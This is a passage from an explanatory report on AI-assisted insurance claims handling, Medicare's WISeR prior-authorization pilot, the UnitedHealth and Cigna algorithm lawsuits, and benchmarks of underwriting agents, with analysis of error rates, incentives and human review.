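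The 65% figure for travel claims comes from Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process*. A claim can be eligible for automation and still need a person, so 65% is probably an upper limit on the share handled without one. Allianz Partners also says that the average claim now takes four days instead of 19, and that it processes 71% of claims within 12 hours. If both figures cover the same claims and measure the same period, the remaining 29% take about 13 days on average. Customers with difficult claims may therefore have gained much less than the average suggests.

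Carrier Management (2025) reports the claims handling cost for Lemonade, a US insurer that says AI has nearly tripled the efficiency of its claims handling. A low handling cost doesn't measure how many claims an insurer's software decides. An insurer could also lower this cost by investigating claims less thoroughly.

Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that Shift's early customers also say they assess claims with more than 99% accuracy. At 99%, 100 claims in 10,000 would be wrong if the figure refers to final decisions, but many more could contain an error if it refers to each step.

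Accuracy is especially hard to define when valuing property damage. The same article covers Finch, which sells claims software to public adjusters, who negotiate with insurers on behalf of policyholders. Finch compared a sample of repair estimates from insurers and public adjusters and found an average difference of nearly 50%. Insurers, public adjusters and Finch all have a financial interest in these figures, but an agent trained to match insurers' estimates could score 99% for accuracy and still underpay many people.

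None of these companies' accounts includes an independently checked rate of wrong payments or wrong refusals. Outsiders also find it hard to get the data. *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (Rabb, 2026) reports that Alabama's Supreme Court ordered the insurer State Farm to disclose its claims-handling procedures, but under court review because they are trade secrets. The Illinois attorney general sued State Farm to obtain policy and claims data by postal area, according to *State Farm Homeowner Lawsuit Alleges Discriminatory Claim Practices* (News Anyway, 2026).

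### Lawsuits over claims software

Claims software has already led to major lawsuits in the United States, though the ones below concern a predictive model and a valuation adjustment, not LLM agents.

In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest US home insurer. She alleged that its fraud-prediction program was biased against Black homeowners, who faced more obstacles than white homeowners when they made claims. News Anyway reports that the case relies on a YouGov survey in six Midwestern states, in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white policyholders to have been asked for extra documents. The survey alone can't show that software caused the gap. State Farm denies wrongdoing.

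In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let the main discrimination claim proceed. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities. At that stage she was judging only the allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that the court limited the first round of evidence gathering to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the case began.

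Whatever the outcome, the allegation points to a weakness in level 3 designs. An insurer can send every refusal to a person and still treat customers unequally if its software pays one group within hours and sends another to a queue. Allianz's British fraud model, Incognito, also refers suspicious claims to an expert. Emerj reports that Allianz UK saved £37.7 million from fraud in the first half of 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how many honest customers had to wait. An insurer should measure, for each group, how often it escalates claims, how long those claims take, and how many it eventually pays in full.

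A small adjustment in how State Farm values written-off cars can affect many people. Policyholders have disputed its "typical negotiation adjustment", which lowers the advertised prices of comparable cars on the assumption that buyers bargain. *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations* (Bongat, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled 10 to 7 in April that about 90,000 Tennessee policyholders could not sue as a group.

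The court held that State Farm had a right to show, for each customer, that it had paid fair market value, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). It did not decide whether the adjustment was fair. State Farm has also argued that regulators approved the valuation software in every state that requires approval, as InsuranceNewsNet's *State Farm ordered to turn over some docs in lawsuit* reports. But State Farm lost two class actions in Seattle over payouts for written-off cars, according to Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses*.

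If a valuation tool wrongly deducted $400 from each of 90,000 drivers' payouts, the drivers would lose $36 million in total, but few would hire a lawyer over $400. An agent using the tool would repeat the error in every letter, and a reviewer who saw only the final value wouldn't notice the deduction. The insurer should therefore show each deduction separately to the reviewer and the customer.

People also mishandle claims, so an agent's errors should be compared with theirs. In May 2026, California's insurance department began an action against State Farm over its handling of claims from the January 2025 wildfires, and is seeking a possible suspension of its licence. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge denies move to dismiss State Farm collusion lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company admits mishandling some claims but denies that it generally does so. The article does not mention AI.

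### Which claims suit automation

Claims are easier to automate when the payout has a low cap, an independent record shows that the loss happened, and the policy clearly covers it. Spoiled food claims have a low cap and fairly clear cover, but a weather record is only indirect proof that the food spoiled. A vet's invoice for routine care documents both the treatment and its price, but a customer can forge one (see "Building the guardrails").

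Allianz is considering agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments, according to *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*. Travel delays are the easiest of these to automate, because an airline's records show how late the flight was and a policy can set a fixed payment for each delay. Among motor claims, a cracked windscreen is a good candidate, but a photograph of a dented bumper may not show the damage behind it. Property damage is the hardest to automate, because even professionals disagree widely about the cost of repairs.

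Even a modest claim can be unsuitable for handling without a person if the cover is unclear, as is common with water damage. News Anyway describes a California couple whose copper pipe burst beneath their house. State Farm told them the damage was not covered and offered $20,000. After a five-year dispute, a jury awarded them more than $639,000, including $500,000 for emotional distress. Few refusals end this way, but a wrong refusal can lose the insurer many times the value of the claim.

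Injury claims lack nearly all the features that make automation safe. Someone with neck pain after a collision may recover in a fortnight or need surgery a year later, and no invoice shows on the first day which will happen. A settlement usually requires the injured person to give up any further claim, so an agent that settled too early could cause an irreversible loss. An agent can still collect the medical records, put them in date order and point out gaps. CLARA Analytics, which sells agents for complex liability and workplace injury claims, says that adjusters stay in control of the decisions.

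Liability is difficult to judge even when the damage is small. Two drivers may each say that the other changed lanes, and the adjuster has to judge which account fits the damage and witness statements. The agent's usual fallback of approving the claim doesn't work as well here, because paying one driver can mean blaming the other, who may then face a higher premium. A person should therefore decide disputed fault, whether the claim is approved or denied.

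Large losses stay with adjusters partly because review costs little compared with the money at stake. They are also too rare for an insurer to test an agent's accuracy on them. An insurer with 300 serious house fires a year would need ten years without an error to show that its agent's error rate was below 1 in 1,000, and it would have replaced the model several times by then.

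## Prior authorization and health-claim denials

Most of the well-known disputes over software refusing valid insurance claims come from health care. Much of the harm that people tend to blame on the algorithm can come instead from payment that rewards refusals, requests that nobody answers, and doctors who sign refusals without examining the case. An insurer that installed a better model and changed nothing else could repeat much of the harm.

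The largest current experiment is WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began on 1 January 2026. It covers traditional Medicare, under which doctors had seldom needed advance approval, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A different private company reviews the requests in each state. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS invited these contractors to use AI.

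The reviews cover 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which are coverings for chronic wounds. CMS had good reason to examine at least the skin substitutes. KFF found that average Medicare spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. They made up 83% of spending on all the targeted services.

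### How a request moves through WISeR

A doctor who plans an epidural injection can ask for approval first or treat the patient and bill Medicare afterwards, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

If she requests authorization first, the contractor checks that the patient, the doctor and the service fall within the pilot. It dismisses requests that fall outside the pilot or lack essential data, without considering medical need. For the rest, software and clinical staff compare the medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. On paper, the rule is approve-only: the contractor can approve a request without a clinician's review, but a clinician must confirm any finding that a request fails the coverage criteria.

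After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. To file a formal appeal, she must first treat the patient, submit the claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. Somebody therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment, which few people are likely to do for an expensive implant.

If the doctor treats the patient first, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The provider has 45 days to send the medical records. If none arrive, Medicare denies the claim without a clinician having reviewed any records.

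The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot's launch notice to Congress before it took effect (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). GAO noted that Medicare's ordinary claims processor approves or denies a claim based on the contractor's decision. Hanson quotes GAO's conclusion that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. GAO ruled on procedure and did not assess whether the contractors decided cases correctly.

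### Payment for refusals that last

A WISeR contractor receives a share of the money Medicare would have spent if it refuses a request and the refusal stands, but earns nothing for approving one. Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims processors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

To calculate a contractor's payment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that area, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, says contractors can earn up to 20% of the savings, according to Courthouse News.

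CMS argues that the scheme discourages wrong refusals. A contractor can earn only one payment for each patient and service, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission. It loses the payment if it later approves the request or if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also audits decisions and pays slow or inaccurate contractors less.

The resubmission and appeal rules deter wrong refusals only when the doctor persists. If she gives up, the contractor keeps its payment for a wrong refusal unless an audit catches it. The penalty for poor quality is also small, at 5–10% of payments, according to a CMS reporting guide cited by Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

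An invented example shows how little that may deter. Suppose a service costs Medicare $1,000 and the contractor receives 20%, leaving the discount aside. If it makes 1,000 correct refusals that last, it earns $200,000. A careless contractor with the full 10% penalty earns $180 per refusal instead of $200. But if its carelessness also produces 112 wrong refusals that nobody contests, it earns

1,112 × $180 = $200,160

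In that case, the penalty has cost the contractor nothing, and careless reviews are probably cheaper to carry out. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a contractor from the pilot, which would be a much stronger deterrent. But CMS would first have to find the wrong refusals, and an audit is the only safeguard here that does not depend on someone complaining. Members of Congress have asked CMS when it will release WISeR audits, according to Healthcare Dive.

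The payment scheme gives contractors a motive to refuse requests, but EFF's accounts of the records do not show a contractor refusing a particular request in order to be paid. An insurer that hires an outside reviewer can avoid this problem by paying the same fee for approvals and refusals and having someone else check a random sample of both.

### Four warnings and a backlog

CMS wrote to four of the six contractors during the pilot's first three months. EFF obtained these letters through its lawsuit and published them on 27 October in a release of more than 800 pages. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the release. The table follows Hanson's account of the letters and replies.

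| Contractor | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February: 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; said it had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February: its portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the release |
| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February: it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late, hurried start; said clinical review was unaffected |
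| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March: blank or incomplete letters, and a pattern of denials that raised questions | None in the release |

Most of these complaints are about letters, portals and queues, which would have delayed patients no matter what software read their records. Only the letter to Virtix contains questions about the refusals themselves. The payment scheme doesn't explain the queues either, because contractors earn nothing from a request until they answer it.

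A rushed launch is a better explanation. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the start that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. But doctors in Ohio still reported long waits in March, and one had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

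PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes a similar fault in Arizona, where a billing mismatch led Medicare to refuse payment for treatments that Zyter had authorized. An insurer that tested only Zyter's decisions would have missed it, so the test has to follow a case through to payment.

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval. He had to return about a month later, so he drove ten hours in total for one injection. In one of the status reports released to EFF, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

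Sixteen Washington hospitals said in an April survey that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Senator Cantwell's office published the survey in its *Snapshot Report*. Neither source is neutral, since the senator opposes WISeR and hospitals lose income when they perform fewer procedures. But CMS's own letters also describe serious delays.

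The contractors' three-day limit doesn't cover the patient's whole wait. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a request sent through the ordinary claims processor may take longer, because the processor has to forward the request and return the answer. The insurer should therefore measure the time from the doctor's first request until the doctor receives a usable answer.

The contractors' replies suggest that some of these faults were temporary. Zyter said its workflows met the deadlines by 28 February, but CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the three-day limit. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot. A delay of a few days could do far more harm in those cases than it does to most patients with long-term back pain.

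### What the approval rates show

Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. Virtix refused more requests than it approved, according to a status report dated 30 March. This low approval rate is a reason to examine the refusals, but it does not show how many were wrong. CMS chose these services because it expected many unnecessary requests.

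The figures for Texas, where the contractor is Cohere Health, are harder to interpret. According to a summary by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit found that 62% of requests were approved at first and a total of 84% after human review, leaving 16% not approved.

A regulator cannot judge the human check until it knows what the 62% measures. If it counts approvals by software before any clinician looked, people then approved 22 of the remaining 38 requests in every 100, and the human check was working. But *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the pilot, describes the 62% as approvals on the doctor's first try. On that reading, clinicians had already confirmed the other 38 refusals, and the contractor later reversed more than half of them, in some cases perhaps only because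 the doctor supplied a missing record.

AASM's summary also gives a national approval rate of 92% for private Medicare Advantage plans. Those plans review many kinds of treatment, while WISeR covers only suspect ones, so the difference in approval rates does not measure error.

Innovaccer gives a much higher figure for Ohio. It had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%, according to a presentation by Innovaccer & Ohio State Medical Association (2026). It was also dismissing about 22% and awaiting medical records for about 15%. These shares add to 117%, so the 80% probably refers only to cases it had decided. If the dismissed and waiting cases don't overlap, it had decided about 28,000 cases and approved about 23,000, or half of all those logged. Many of the dismissals were probably correct, since some requests were for services outside the pilot.

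### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

The strongest evidence that WISeR changed patients' treatment comes from a research letter in *JAMA*. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University used a dataset of 310 million patient records to compare the six pilot states with other states. After the pilot began, the volume of targeted services fell by about 20% relative to the other states. Epidural injections fell by about 15% between January and June. The volume of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the fall.

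The letter cannot show whether patients needed the missing treatment. A fall in volume includes unnecessary injections that the contractor rightly refused, necessary ones that it wrongly refused, those still waiting in June, and those that doctors never requested because they expected trouble. Even a perfect audit of refusals would miss the injections that doctors never requested.

Researchers would need medical records to separate these groups, and would have to follow the patients to see whether their pain worsened or they had surgery. The Congressional Research Service says CMS chose states it could compare with others in the same claims-processing region, which at least makes a careful comparison possible. CMS has also hired the research firm Mathematica to assess whether the pilot cuts spending without reducing quality. The contract runs for more than seven years, according to HigherGov,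 so a final answer may come after the pilot ends in 2031.

Congress may end the WISeR pilot sooner. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal resolution, and a House bill that would have barred spending on the pilot stalled. Hanson reports that the temporary funding law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### What the AI does, and what the clinicians do

Little public information exists about the software. Cohere says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". The personal website syamadusumilli.pages.dev describes a more agent-like product from Genzeon, in which fixed automation handles intake, agentic AI summarises clinical documents and compares them with guidelines, and clinicians review complex or borderline cases. This description doesn't establish how Genzeon uses the product in New Jersey. EFF has asked CMS for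 any tests of the contractors' software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), but EFF's September account of the records includes no results.

WISeR is therefore good evidence about launching an AI-assisted review system in a hurry, but it doesn't reliably show how accurate LLM agents are. Software that never denies a request itself can still cause a wrong denial, for example if the summary it gives a reviewer leaves out a course of physiotherapy.

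CMS responds to these concerns by saying that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" (quoted in the Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). EFF asks whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software. The experiments on automation bias support that concern (see "Making human review catch errors").

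The two contractors could realistically have staffed a proper review of the 20,000 refusals. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 3,300 hours over three months, or seven or eight full-time clinicians across both contractors. CMS could check whether clinicians properly reviewed the refusals by requiring logs of how long they spent on each one and how often they disagreed with the software.

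### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Before WISeR, the best-known dispute concerned nH Predict, a predictive model used by UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. It compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long she will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It cannot detect a new complication from a nurse's notes, which an LLM agent might be able to do.

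In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the estimates to end payment for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions and instead helps staff and families plan the patient's care.

The lawsuit's most quoted claim is that the model has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the allegation that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. The lawsuit also says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct would be unknown, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

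The health news site STAT reported that managers had set employees a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the model predicted. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool drives its decisions. If STAT's account is right, a more accurate model would not have solved the problem, because employees who used their own judgment risked missing the target. CMS's guidance on such tools, which forbids a Medicare Advantage plan to end care on a prediction alone, would also have little effect in practice.

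A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This finding does not prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. The plaintiffs argue that their plan documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The judge ruled only on the allegations, so the decision does not establish that the model decided anyone's care.

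### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system is simpler still. It compares the code for a treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that treatment. If the codes match, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, the claim goes into a batch that a company doctor signs.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours if each claim had taken ten minutes. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

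Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and procedures. It also said that the check happens after treatment and so does not stop patients from receiving care. The timing does distinguish PxDx from prior authorization, but the patient can still have to pay the bill. A mismatch of codes also does not prove that the test was unnecessary, because nobody opened the patient's notes, which may be the only place the doctor recorded a good reason for it.

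PxDx also shows that an approve-only rule can fail in practice even when it is formally in place. Software paid the matching claims and a doctor signed every refusal, but at 1.2 seconds a claim the doctor could add almost nothing to the software's result, so refusals were effectively at level 4.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. As in the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs rely on wording in their plans that promised a decision by a doctor. Neither ruling settled the facts, and anyone citing these cases should check the court records for later decisions. Before automating a step, an insurer should read its own policy documents, because they may promise a human decision that the law does not require.

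### Which failures would carry over to an agent

| | WISeR | nH Predict | PxDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI of several kinds, mostly undescribed | Predictive model | Fixed matching of codes |
| Typical error of the software | Unknown | An estimate that does not fit the patient | A valid reason that the codes don't show |
| Human check | A clinician for each refusal; time unknown | Staff allegedly held to the estimate | Doctors signing in batches, as reported |
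| Delay | Serious in the first months | Not the main complaint | Not the main complaint |

An insurer can learn almost nothing from the errors of nH Predict and PxDx about how often an LLM agent would misjudge a request. An agent could read the notes and find a complication or the doctor's reason for ordering the care. It could also attribute another person's history to the patient or overlook a page, mistakes that neither older system could make.

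The organisational failures carry over much more directly. An employee under pressure to match a predicted length of stay could face the same pressure to match an agent's recommendation. Batch signing might become harder to detect, because an agent can write a different, plausible explanation for each refusal, making it look as though someone had considered each patient individually.

### Systems that only approve or gather documents

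The alternative is to let software approve clear requests and send the rest to clinicians without a recommendation. Cohere says its software works roughly this way, but the company also reviews requests under a scheme that pays it only for refusals. Under that scheme, the company loses a possible payment with each automatic approval, which gives it a reason to make the software approve fewer requests. The approve-only rule stops the software from refusing a request, but it doesn't limit how many requests the software sends to clinicians.

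Companies publish speed figures far more readily than accuracy figures. The same personal website that describes Genzeon's product says Cohere reports that one of its tools streamlines about 80% of submissions from pre-approved providers and cuts the time they spend on each by 55%. Neither figure measures how many approvals were wrong, and no independently checked error rate for such a system appears to be public.

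An insurer could cheaply measure the error rate of automatic approvals by having clinicians review a random sample. If they reviewed 300 and found no errors, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below 1%. Clinicians should review some automatic approvals in the same queue as the unresolved requests, because a clinician who sees only unresolved requests may come to expect refusals. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 requests fail the criteria and the software correctly approves 600. The other 400 then contain all 80 bad requests, so the share a clinician should refuse rises from 8% to 20%.

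WISeR has its own form of automatic approval, which exempts doctors with good records from review. A doctor qualifies if she submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and the contractor approves at least 90% of them. Contractors may lower that threshold but not raise it. Lowering it costs them money, since they cannot earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests, but Virtix Health sets its threshold at 80%, according to its *WISeR Model* page. This is some evidence that contractors don't always choose the rule that produces the most refusals, although having fewer requests to review would also help Virtix meet its deadlines.

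Ten requests are a very small sample for judging a doctor. If a quarter of her requests fail the criteria, she still has about a 24% chance of getting nine or ten out of ten approved. Afterwards, the contractor may ask her for records in no more than ten cases a year. Even if all ten were sound, up to about a quarter of her requests could be unjustified. This check may be acceptable for a cheap injection, but it is too weak for a permanently implanted stimulator, because needless surgery harms the patient as well as Medicare.

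Having an agent gather documents is safer than having it approve requests, because a clinician still decides every case. In this cautious level 1 design for Texas, the agent proposes no answer. The agent should link each statement to the original page and leave a criterion blank if it finds nothing relevant, so that the clinician knows what to look for.

The best time for an agent to flag missing records is before the doctor sends the request. CMS's guide allows contractors to prompt doctors with evidence-based advice while they fill in the form. If an agent flagged a missing physiotherapy record that was required, the doctor could attach it, and the patient would avoid a refusal and a second wait. A contractor paid for refusals that stand has little reason to build that feature, but a health plan that pays for its own staff time would save the cost of handling the request twice.

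## Underwriting

An underwriter's mistake usually takes much longer to discover than a claims adjuster's. A warehouse with no sprinklers, for example, may go many years without a fire.

Suppose an agent accepts 1,000 small businesses, including 50 it should have turned away. If a sound business has a 2% chance of a claim each year and an unsound one has a 6% chance, the insurer can expect 22 claims a year instead of 20. Chance alone often moves the yearly count by four or five, so the insurer would need about 20 years of claims to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. With 10,000 policies, it would still need about two years. The insurer can't rely on its claims record to test the agent, so experienced underwriters have to re-examine a random sample of the files the agent accepted.

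Old decisions also keep affecting an insurer's accounts. dpa-AFX's *AIG Q3 Profit Rises* (2026) reports that underwriting income at AIG, a large US insurer, fell to $564 million from $793 million a year earlier, because AIG gained less from lowering its estimates of losses from previous years and had higher catastrophe losses.

An agent can repeat the same error across many policies, and a single catastrophe can then lead to claims on all of them. If an agent misreads the flood map for one river valley and accepts 200 shops there, one flood could bring 200 claims of £150,000, or £30 million in total. Forty human underwriters would also make mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one. The insurer can reduce this risk with a hard limit on the total value the agent may accept in any one area or trade.

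Unfair prices are hard to detect because a customer who pays £660 doesn't know that a similar customer paid £600, so she has no reason to complain.

### An agent with a critic

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested a level 2 design in which a second agent challenges the first agent's recommendation before an underwriter sees it. The first agent reads the submission, looks up the insurer's guidelines and recommends binding, declining or referring the risk. The second agent checks each stated fact against the submission, looks for guideline violations and invents at least one scenario to test the recommendation. The first agent then revises its answer once. Both agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and have read-only tools, and the underwriter makes the binding decision.

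In one case, a restaurant's application stated that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent working alone recommended the standard restaurant rate. When the critic pointed out the conflict, the agent made its recommendation conditional on finding out how much alcohol the restaurant sold.

The 500 test cases came from a dataset built by Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI. Roy and Singh call the cases "expert-validated", but they were not real submissions. Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with an invented insurer and thousands of invented companies that qualified underwriters checked for realism. It's unclear how closely the test followed that dataset, because Roy and Singh describe inspection reports and premium calculations, and Snorkel's list of tasks and inputs includes neither.

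They compared the agent with and without its critic, using expert decisions as the correct answers:

| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions in the 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Risky applications it would have accepted | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Cases with invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Important risk factors found | 88% | 95% |
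| Contradictions noticed in altered cases | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unfamiliar types of insurance left to a person | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of the model per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The fall from 18 wrong acceptances to five matters most, because these errors stay hidden. Five in 500 is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. The extra 26 cents is trivial compared with the cost of one bad policy. The critic adds some work, since about one in eight of its objections was unfounded.

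The critic also shares the first agent's blind spots. In one case, neither agent recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule. Roy and Singh did not test a critic built on a different model.

The comparison with people is weak. The manual process scored 100% by definition, because the experts' decisions were the answer key. Manual work took a median of 120 minutes per case, against 5–10 minutes for an underwriter to review the AI's recommendation. The experiment did not measure how many of the five remaining bad risks an underwriter would catch during that short review. Roy and Singh warn of automation bias and describe their results as an upper bound on performance in production.

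*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 tasks involving a fictional insurer created by Snorkel. Accuracy ranged from 30% to about 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. The paper reports consistency for two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their scores dropped by about 20% when an agent had to succeed on all four attempts at a task.

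Models also confused this insurer's rules with general knowledge of the industry. In 58–66% of product recommendation tasks, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products the insurer didn't sell. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost always right when the correct answer was unsurprising, but only 66% of the time when it was most surprising. An insurer should therefore test an agent most heavily on the rules its competitors don't share. All of these models now have successors, so the percentages are out of date, but any model's training data will include more about common industry practice than about one insurer's private manual.

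### Small commercial policies without an underwriter

Richardson and colleagues' system works at level 3. It accepts or rejects applications for a business owner's policy, a standard package of cover for small firms, and refers unclear ones to a person.

All the data were synthetic. A language model wrote a 143-page guidebook with rules for 127 types of business, and the team created five applications for each type, making 635. Of each five, one met every rule, one plainly broke a rule, and one required the system to combine facts. For example, a shop might lease 12,000 square feet and use half for groceries, when the guidebook allows less than 5,000 for groceries. The last two each lacked an important fact. Simulated outside records supplied it for one but not the other. Human reviewers checked the applications and the expected answers.

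The team compared three designs. In the simplest, one model decided each application using a fixed extract from the guidebook. The second design searched the guidebook for relevant passages before deciding. The agentic design used three agents: one sorted the applications, one searched sources, including outside data, for missing rules or facts, and one checked calculations and combined facts. If the program couldn't read a model's answer, the case went to a person.

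With GPT-5.2, the designs decided these shares of applications correctly:

| Type of application | One model | With guidebook search | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Plainly breaks a rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact is in outside data | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact is nowhere | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
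| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The agentic design improved results, but searching the guidebook did not help overall. Even with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, the agentic design scored 85.1%, better than GPT-5.2 working alone. The agentic design took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6. The team also measured how closely each explanation matched the correct reason, and the agentic design scored highest (0.78 against 0.71 for one model). That score measures similarity of meaning, so a wrong explanation in similar words could still score well.

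The agentic design improved most over the single model on the 127 applications where the correct answer was that no decision could be made yet. The single model made an unsupported decision on 55 of them, and the agentic design did so on 20.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this system could issue policies on its own. Only 127 applications should have been accepted, and the same number met every rule in the first category, so apparently every harder application should have been rejected or referred. The test therefore didn't measure whether the system could accept a good business with a complicated application.

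The agentic design accepted all 127 good applications and made about 86 mistakes on the 508 that it should have rejected or referred. Richardson and colleagues do not report how many of those mistakes were wrong acceptances. If half were, the system would have issued 170 policies, 43 of them (a quarter) wrongly. The share would be lower in a normal stream of applications, which would contain more good ones. The team has published its results for each application, so an insurer could count the wrong acceptances before copying the design.

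The system also rejects applicants without a person's review. If it were only allowed to approve applications, a person would decide the cases it now rejects, and more than half of the applications in this dataset deserved rejection.

### What insurers use now

Automatic acceptance is much older than language models. When a driver buys motor cover on a website, she chooses answers from menus, a rule engine checks whether she is eligible, and a pricing formula sets the premium. Similarly, in accelerated underwriting, life insurers let some applicants skip the medical examination based on a questionnaire, prescription records and often a predictive model. These systems can issue a policy without an underwriter, so they already run at level 3. But they work from fixed fields, so their record is little evidence of how well an agent would decide from a broker's email.

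An insurer can combine the two by letting an agent fill in the fields and using the existing rules to decide whether to accept the applicant. Before that decision, the applicant should confirm the fields, with the ones the agent inferred clearly marked. If she overlooks an error, the insurer might later use it to dispute her claim.

AIG uses language models mainly to help its underwriters. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG's GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes 'Beyond Expectations'* (2026) reports that its tool, AIG Assist, had reached seven more lines of business by early 2026, including Lexington, AIG's unit for unusual risks, and that a wider launch was planned in North America, Britain and elsewhere. Speaking to analysts as chief executive, Peter Zaffino called the agents "companions that operate alongside our teams" (Insurance Journal, *AIG's Zaffino*, 2026). They supply information, give advice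 based on past cases and challenge the underwriter's decisions. He did not describe an agent that binds policies, and his account fits levels 1 and 2.

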